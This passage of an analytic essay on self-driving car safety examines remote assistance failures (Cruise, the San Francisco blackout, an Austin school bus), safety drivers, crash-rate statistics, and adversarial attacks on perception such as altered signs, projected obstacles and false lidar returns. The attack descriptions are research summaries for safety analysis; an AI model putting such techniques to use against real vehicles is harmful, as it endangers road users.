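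It is less clear what Cruise's remote assistants knew, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. They connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again. One later told Cruise that they had seen the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Koopman infers that the team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, which is plausible, but they could have noticed these things without realising that the pedestrian was under the car. Cruise first classed the crash as minor because of the remote team's description.

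Cruise's early public account left out the failure of the safe stop. It described a hit-and-run driver and a robotaxi that braked hard, so anyone who relied on it had no reason to question what the robotaxi did next.

### The San Francisco blackout

A remote check would have prevented the dragging, but two years later, in the same city, hundreds of cars were left standing in traffic because they needed remote checks.

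On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It can also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion.

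In its filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to be counting stops. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the outage area, so the average was about two long stops per car. Waymo at first declined to release the number of stops (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), claiming it was a trade secret.

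The stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Before Waymo explained the stoppages, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation best fits the last of these. Most cars drove on after a delay, which suggests that they could still receive help and use it. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. A system that handles each request separately may answer a car that can't move because the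 car blocking it is further down the queue.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems mostly right, but the software also determined how often the cars requested help. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

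### Why the cars stalled together

Two Waymo cars running the same software made the same mistake when they hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. During the blackout, identical software also created a shortage of people to help, because all the cars met the same unusual condition on the same evening, followed the same rule about when to request help, and sent their requests to the same team.

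In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 vehicles. That can be enough if the cars need help at unrelated times. The calculation below uses 800 cars and, generously, all 70 assistants. The other numbers are illustrative.

- On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once an hour and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet sends about 13 requests a minute, which keeps about 7 assistants busy. Because the requests are unrelated, 15 assistants would almost always be enough.
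- In a blackout, each car asks again after every three minutes of driving. To answer every request at once, Waymo would need about 114 assistants.
- Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. Each of the 800 cars then gets an answer every 800 ÷ 140 = 5.7 minutes on average. It drives for 3 of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.7.
- At any moment, about 380 cars are standing still.

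Halving the staff to 35 assistants would triple the time each car stands still, to 8.4 minutes per request. Real delays could be longer, because a waiting car also holds up the cars behind it.

Human drivers also cause jams at junctions where the traffic lights are out. But each driver decides when to go without waiting for a central office, and one driver's hesitation does not make a thousand others hesitate. A rule to stop and ask can therefore be safe when one car follows it but harmful when a large fleet does. Companies can miss this problem even if they test a single car at a failed traffic light many times.

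Waymo has since changed the rule. In a regional outage, it can now send the whole fleet an instruction that lets cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking a person, as one of its directors explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a check that Waymo once considered worthwhile. Every car receives the same instruction, so a mistake in it would affect the whole fleet.

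Two other fleet-wide stoppages had different causes, and an instruction about dark signals would not have helped with either. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries (Caixin Global (2026)). The early reports do not establish whether the fault was in the cars or in a central service they all used. Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

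Smith argues that the definition of a safe stop needs a minimum standard. If a car simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks the system is arguably Level 3, which may still need a person to take over, rather than Level 4, as Waymo claims. The cars would not have received answers to their questions any faster under a stricter definition, but Waymo might have been forced to plan for what they would do while they waited.

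### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant's answer must be correct as well as prompt to be useful. Waymo's assistants advise the car but do not steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The company has assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped car.

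At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

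The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The other five of the six vehicles were ordinary traffic, which did no better that morning. The Waymo car had done better than they had until the assistant answered. This failure also differed from the software defect behind Waymo's recall a month earlier, because the car was already doing the right thing and changed course only after falling back on a person's answer.

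The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant could see, or how long the answer took. The assistant may have seen only a few images and missed a flashing light or a distant stop arm, or may have joined too late to see the bus pull up and open its doors. The investigation may also find a simpler explanation, such as a hurried click.

All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. A car may well reject an instruction to drive into a wall, since its sensors can detect the wall. But it asks whether a bus has its signals on because its software could not tell, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

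The car could still give some weight to its original evidence. Suppose its software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the signals are on, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. Before the answer, the odds are 4 to 1 that the signals are on. A "no" is 19 times as likely if they are off as if they are on (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so the odds become 4 to 19. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that the signals are on, which is far too high when children may be crossing and waiting would take only a minute or so. A sensible rule would be to stay put and ask a second person.

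Even 17 per cent may be too optimistic, because the figure depends on assistants being as accurate on these questions as on others. Whatever made the scene hard for the software to interpret, such as an awkward camera angle, may also make it hard for a person who sees only the same camera's view.

Remote assistance also depends on a working data link, which an enemy in war would try to jam. In peacetime the greater concern is that outsiders know little about how well it works. Markey's office found that companies set their own limits on the delay between car and assistant. After the blackout, Cummings argued that governments should regulate how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many cars it has per remote operator, although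 its published totals imply about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty.

### The operator in Tempe

Unlike a remote assistant, a safety driver is in the car, has seen the scene develop and can brake without a data link. The Tempe crash shows why a safety driver may still fail.

As Uber's test car approached Elaine Herzberg, an in-car camera recorded the operator looking down for a long time towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. After looking up, she began to steer left only 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

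Operators become complacent because they usually have nothing to do. Each uneventful lap gives them more reason to believe that the system works and that they can safely look away. Better software can make this worse, because operators get less practice at intervening and have less reason to expect a problem.

The response times that Exponent collected for the Cruise crash help show how much time a supervisor needs. In the research it cites, attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Unlike these drivers, a supervisor must also take control of the car, so the times are better treated as minimums.

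In Tempe, radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. An operator who noticed her then and responded in 2 to 3 seconds would have used up 40 to 60 metres. Full braking, at the rate Tempe police measured, would have taken about 22 metres more. That would have left 25 to 45 metres to spare, or between 1.2 and 2.2 seconds at the car's original speed.

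The calculation supports the NTSB's conclusion, but the margin is small, and a supervisor, unlike an ordinary driver, needs some of it to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself. If she takes over whenever a pedestrian appears, the company learns little about its software, but waiting to see what the car does may use up the whole margin.

The operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, slightly faster than is typical for an expected hazard. By then nobody could have stopped the car in time. The software's alert came too late to help even an attentive person who relied on it.

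Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash does not refute this, because an operator too distracted to anticipate a collision is still very unlikely to miss one that has just happened, and the Cruise car needed someone to keep it still after the collision. A safety driver is probably most reliable when the danger is obvious and stopping is enough, and least reliable when a quiet road suddenly becomes dangerous.

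### When the fallback shares the fault

A fallback is useful only if it tends to work in situations where the main system fails. Suppose the software mishandles one scene in 10,000 and the fallback fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one scene in a million. But if the fallback fails in half of the scenes the software mishandles, both fail in one scene in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

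The recorded failures of the cars and their fallbacks were related. Cruise's car pulled over using the same tracking data that had already lost the pedestrian. In Austin and Tempe the fallback was a person who could in principle have corrected the software, but the remote assistant in Austin lacked context and the operator in Tempe looked up only a second before the crash. The blackout that made the cars uncertain also made their helpers unavailable.

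Some fallbacks avoid this by using separate information. The check that finally stopped the Cruise car compared the speeds of its wheels and used no data about pedestrians, so the tracking error could not affect it. But it took about four seconds to react after the car began dragging the pedestrian. Volvo's factory braking, which Uber had switched off, was also independent of the main software. A separate system can disagree with the main one, though, so engineers have to decide which controls the brakes.

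## How often it happens, and what a good safety record does not show

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco show how an automated car can fail, but not how often. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that crash counts alone don't show this either, because they also depend on the miles driven and on how likely someone is to report an incident. Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for a proper comparison with human drivers.

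### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page the company updates regularly, compares their crashes with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

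Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often report nothing, so each study needed a way to make the two records comparable. Waymo concentrates on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. Teoh and colleagues read 736 crash reports from all the companies and judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78 per cent of the crashes. Of the rest, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

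| Study | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Waymo | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60 to 75) |
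| Teoh and colleagues | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68 to 89) |

Waymo shows its intervals only in graphs, so the ones in its rows come from a simple calculation based on its crash counts, which treats the human rates as exact. The first row is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the human rate would predict. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, even though three is a small number.

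The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Small samples can mislead. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes than human drivers have, but this was based on only three crashes, and the uncertainty interval ran from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. Over more than five times the mileage, Waymo counts nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected.

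Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers can also mix up units. In 2022 American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

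### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo wrote the larger study of its own product, and some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). But Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can check its counts against the crash reports it must file with NHTSA.

Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but they relied on its mileage figures and on crash narratives that the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that such narratives apparently tend to present the company's car as the victim. Jang used a language model to judge from the narratives which vehicle had struck the other, then compared its answers with a separate field that records where each vehicle was hit. In 26 crashes that field indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle,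 but the model's answer matched in only 7. Automated cars still did well when Jang used the contact records instead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

The choice of human benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues makes neither adjustment and includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, where driving may be easier. Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human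 drivers under either benchmark, but the size of the reduction in any one city is much less certain than the intervals suggest.

Waymo also chose where to operate. Analysts object that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this objection because it comes from the same cities, but it can't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Neither study covers much driving in snow, and both exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes in 2026.

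Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that, among automated cars generally, this explains about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. So empty cars may exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain a similar reduction in crashes violent enough to set off an airbag.

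Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and many old cars. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than those in the latest generation of vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap. Removing bad drivers from the benchmark is harder, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

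*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every company's cars depend on remote human helpers. Waymo answers that its assistants supply information and that its crash rates describe the service as it actually runs. Both points are sound. One assistant for about 43 cars cannot watch them all at once, so the software must do nearly all of the driving. But the mileage includes times when a car stopped for help, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many crashes that help prevented. The record therefore measures the software and its helpers together, connected by a working data link.

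### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes, because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The reason lies in some simple mathematics. If fatal crashes happen at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e* to the power −*rn*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

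*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If no event occurs in *n* miles, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning in 2016 to the human fatality rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. If one death occurred, the 3 would rise to about 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles. To show that it was five times as safe, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive almost 1.4 billion miles.

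The human rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so RAND's figure is still about right.

The IIHS study shows that an absence of deaths can prove little. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At the rate of 2.2, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33 per cent chance of having none.

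At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's cars had one or none, that would be significant evidence, by the usual 95 per cent standard, that they do better than human drivers. Two would narrowly miss that standard. Waymo's page does not give the number of fatal crashes, but it must be small, because the company counted only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death.

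All of this assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when the software keeps changing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about one version of an AI system may no longer be valid after an update and that engineers should retest the affected parts. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each version. Most updates probably improve the cars, so the pooled record may understate how safe they are now. But Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault, which miles driven before that release could not have revealed.

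Liu and colleagues propose estimating crash rates by filling simulated traffic with dangerous manoeuvres and then correcting for their inflated frequency. If a certain kind of cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles on real roads but once in 100 simulated miles, each simulated crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Engineers can then estimate a rate that would otherwise take billions of miles to measure. The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated road users are, and the method can't estimate the danger of a situation that never comes up in the simulation.

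### Why a safe average can hide a weakness

A crash rate is an average over all the scenes a car meets, weighted by how often each occurs, so rare scenes barely affect it even if the car handles them terribly. In the invented example below, rare scenes make up 0.03 per cent of miles, about the share that Xu and colleagues found in Waymo's driving logs.

| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Machine crashes per million miles |
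|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 99.97% | 4 | 1 |
| Rare scenes | 0.03% | 40 | 1,000 |
| All driving | 100% | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The machine has 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall, the same reduction that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, but in rare scenes it is 25 times as dangerous. The overall figure would be much the same if the machine were safer than people in every scene. The advantage also depends on the mix of scenes. If rare scenes became ten times as common, making up about 0.3 per cent of miles, the same machine would crash as often as the human drivers.

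Waymo argues that its cars now drive so much that they regularly meet situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that their crash rate could not be so low if they handled many of these badly. This is right for fairly common situations. The low crash rate also means that all the rare failures together can be doing only limited harm on the roads Waymo uses now. But it doesn't show how the cars would perform where the rare situations were common. It also doesn't show how they would perform against an opponent, because the cars were driven among people who mean no harm.

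Crash rates also leave out failures that happen not to cause a crash. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes and blocked an ambulance during a blackout. As far as the public record shows, none of these failures added a collision to Waymo's statistics.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses a question that crash rates can't answer: how likely is the next incident to be of a type nobody has recorded before? The answer is roughly the number of types that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents:

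chance of a new type ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *N*

To see why, we can remove one incident from the list and ask whether its type would be new to someone who had seen only the others. It would be if that type appears only once in the whole list. Doing this for each incident in turn gives *N*₁ surprises in *N* attempts.

Among the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, four types occurred once each: backing, hitting a fixed object, hitting a pedestrian and hitting a motorcyclist. The estimate is 4 ÷ 64, or about 6 per cent.

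Waymo's recalls lead to a very different answer. Eight of them between February 2024 and November 2026 concerned a towed pickup, a utility pole, chains and gates, school buses, flooded roads, construction zones (twice) and police hand signals. Six of these hazards appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next recall will concern a new hazard is 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent.

The estimates differ mainly because the IIHS categories are broad. "Backing" covers any crash in reverse, whatever caused it, and the study uses so few types that a new one is unlikely to appear. The recalls identify particular hazards, which are more relevant to brittleness. But eight is a tiny sample, and the formula assumes that incidents are drawn at random from an unchanging mix. Waymo tries to fix each hazard after a recall, which makes repeats less likely and raises the estimate. The 75 per cent figure is too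 rough to use as a forecast, but it suggests that the list of hazards is far from complete.

### Four kinds of crash in California

Cummings and her co-author B. Bauchwitz looked at what went wrong in each crash. They sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four categories, which Cummings describes in her paper on weapons:

- Possible false detections (50 per cent): another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, apparently after it had braked for something that wasn't there.
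- Unexpected actions by others (33 per cent): the car coped badly with something another road user did.
- Missed detections (10 per cent): the car failed to register a real obstacle, such as a pole or a gate.
- Planning mistakes (7 per cent): the car detected everything correctly and chose a bad path, for example around a bicycle.

If these shares are right, failing to detect a real object was a fairly small part of the problem, and most of the rest came from responding to things that were not there or were unexpected. Cummings adds that designers had anticipated only the two smaller categories. That claim seems too strong for false detections, since by 2018 Uber had built in a one-second braking delay to deal with false alarms.

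Cummings puts each crash in one category, although several can apply. The crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian goes under unexpected actions, because another car threw her into the robotaxi's path. But the robotaxi also lost track of her, which is a missed detection, and then pulled over, which is a planning mistake.

In the IIHS data, which cover all states, Cruise had 38 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation in 2023 and Waymo had 16. Cruise stopped driverless service that October, so the percentages may describe Cruise's cars better than they describe any robotaxi now on the road.

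### Rear-end crashes and phantom braking

In the largest category, 50 per cent of automated-car crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The share for human drivers is about 30 per cent, and Cummings infers phantom braking from the difference. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reports that her finding comes from more than 200 crashes at three companies. The high share of crashes from behind is well established. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) put it higher, at 73 per cent of crashes in autonomous mode in California.

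But an automated car can be hit from behind in a high share of its crashes without any phantom braking. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. Over the same distance, an automated car is also hit from behind 30 times but has only 30 other crashes instead of 70. Its share is 50 per cent because it avoids more crashes of other kinds. Waymo's data show a similar pattern. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48 per cent of its injury crashes and 17 per cent of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has roughly half as many of them per mile as the benchmark.

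A rate per mile is therefore a better test. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind, a rate 40 per cent lower than for human drivers. The interval runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, so the true rate could be about the same as for human drivers but is unlikely to be much higher. This is evidence against frequent phantom braking in Waymo's cars, at least the kind that causes significant crashes. It gives little information about minor bumps, which the study excluded, or about Cruise, which did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

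Jang also checked whether the car was moving when the other vehicle hit it. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars. Jang sees no sign here that abrupt braking makes other vehicles hit automated cars more often. The figures only weakly support that reading, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may still be rolling when the vehicle behind reaches it, so phantom braking could produce a lower stationary share like this one. A stationary car may also have stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there.

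Even a sudden stop need not involve a false detection. An automated car may brake for a real pedestrian whom the driver behind has not noticed, or give way where a person would have kept going. Such stops would result from planning or driving style, which better sensors would not change. Investigators would need the sensor log from the seconds before each crash to tell these cases apart, and the federal reports do not contain it. We should therefore treat the 50 per cent as a rough upper limit on the share of crashes in the California sample that involved a false detection.

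### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

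This crash is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's statistics, where human drivers would have had 93. But the 93 is for average drivers, and a parent at the school would more likely ask what a careful driver would have done. Waymo uses a model of such a driver, sober and with eyes on the hazard, in its own tests of collision avoidance.

The answer depends heavily on the speed a careful driver would have chosen before the girl appeared. The table below assumes she came into view 5 metres ahead and that every car brakes at 8 m/s². The human response time of 1.1 seconds is at the fast end of the range for an expected hazard, and the car's response time of 0.3 seconds is invented.

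| Driver | Speed beforehand | Response time | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 17 mph | 0.3 s | 5.9 m | 8 mph |
| Alert human | 17 mph | 1.1 s | 12.0 m | 17 mph |
| Alert human who has slowed down | 10 mph | 1.1 s | 6.2 m | 10 mph |
| Automated car that has slowed down | 10 mph | 0.3 s | 2.6 m | Stops in time |

At the same speed, the automated car does far better than the person because it responds sooner. It does only slightly better than a person who has slowed to 10 mph, and a person driving at 8 mph would have stopped in time. So whether the machine did better or worse than a careful human depends on whether a careful human would have been driving at 10 mph or 8 mph. The last row suggests a stricter standard, since a car that responds this fast could have avoided the girl altogether by slowing down first.

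It isn't obvious how slowly the car should have been going. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all reasons to expect a child in the road. The agency opened its investigation to find out whether the car had been appropriately cautious in those conditions. The NTSB's preliminary account gives neither the speed at impact nor the moment when the girl first became visible, so nobody outside the investigation can replace the assumptions in the table with facts.

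## What happens when people try to confuse a car

Waymo's crash record comes from streets where nearly everyone wants its cars to get past safely, whereas an enemy in war would want a machine to fail. The closest civilian evidence comes from people who tried to make a car fail. Most are security researchers, who have tested altered road signs, projected images and false laser returns. Others were protesters in San Francisco who used traffic cones.

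### Average loss and worst loss

Let *x* be a scene as the car's sensors receive it, *p*(*x*) the share of driving in which that scene occurs, and *L*(*x*) the harm the car does in it. Ordinary safety is the average harm over the scenes that occur:

average loss = Σ *p*(*x*) *L*(*x*)

An opponent does not wait for scenes to occur. If *A* is the set of scenes the opponent can produce, safety depends on the worst of them:

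worst loss = max *L*(*x*), for *x* in *A*

Miles driven are a sample from *p*, so they can put a limit on the average loss but not on the worst loss. Suppose a certain pattern on a stop sign would make a car fail to stop every time, and the pattern turns up by chance once in 10 billion miles. There is a 97 per cent chance that Waymo's cars would not have met it in 271 million miles, and it adds almost nothing to the average loss. But anyone who discovers the pattern can print it and put it on a stop sign at a busy junction.

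When hazards arise by chance, fixing a rare one lowers the average loss a little, whatever other hazards remain, but if an opponent is choosing the hazards, the same fix helps only until they switch to the next most harmful one.

Real opponents are weaker than the formula suggests, because they can choose a sticker but not the light, the angle or the speed of the approaching car. A more realistic measure takes the average harm that follows from each action *a* and then picks the highest:

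loss against an opponent = max over *a* of Σ *p*(*x* | *a*) *L*(*x*)

The opponent also has to find the best action, which may take time, money or access to the software. Most of the experiments below test how well a trick still works after ordinary changes in the scene, and how much its designer needs to know.

### Altered road signs

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers could make recognition software misread a road sign. The method works because a network relies on patterns a person would not notice. A search program repeatedly changes a small patch and keeps the changes that make the network's answer worse. The result may look like graffiti to a driver. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example, and Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini have since used the idea in an argument about autonomous weapons.

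Early tests mostly used academic software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks, including the 2018 method, on four car models from best-selling brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' sign readers. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed patterns to fool public programs and tested whether the patterns also fooled the cars.

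Researchers tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, public program and car, three times each, and 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on unfamiliar software.

The other two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign reader. An opponent has no reason to use the 28 that fail, so the 6.7 per cent figure understates the risk to that car's owner. But each combination had only three runs, all at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and a pattern that works at 5 mph may not work at 30.

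Wang and colleagues also discovered that three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. After a one-second view, the sign was still on record a minute later, and the car cleared it only on passing the spot. This affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Suppose the software gets *m* separate chances to read a sign on the approach, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *x*:

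- To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, which has probability *x*ᵐ.
- To make the car register a false sign, it need succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

If *x* is 50 per cent and *m* is 5, hiding the sign works 3 per cent of the time and faking one works 97 per cent of the time. Storing signs therefore protects a car against missed detections but exposes it to false ones.

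Wang and colleagues suggest that this storage is a major reason the attacks failed, but their own results give only limited support for that. The one car that stored nothing resisted all six patterns they tried on it, and the only car they fooled did store signs. Differences between the carmakers' software and the public programs may matter more.

An opponent who can practise on the target car should do better. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered signs that one commercial car's sign reader consistently misread in real driving. This fits the later tests, in which one of several cars was also vulnerable.

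A car that misreads a sign or misses an object may still drive normally, because tracking and planning can make up for the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks caused misdetection rates above 70 per cent but had no effect on the complete driving system. But it cites another test in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

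### Projected and printed obstacles

In 2020 Nassi and colleagues showed that driver-assistance systems could respond to a projected picture of a person or a road sign as if it were real. A picture projected on the road has no height, so lidar would measure a flat surface. A car with only cameras has to distinguish the projection from a real object using the image.

Printed posters on the road can have the same effect. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes one such attack, which made a camera-based detector register obstacles that did not exist. Wrinkles in the poster usually just moved the false obstacle, but changes in lighting or printed colour could defeat the attack, especially when the poster imitated the road surface. The researchers did not test it in rain or at night, and they expect it would do poorly there.

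### False lidar returns

A second laser aimed at a lidar can add returns from objects that aren't there or drown out returns from real ones. Until recently, researchers had done this only at close range, against stationary or slow-moving sensors.

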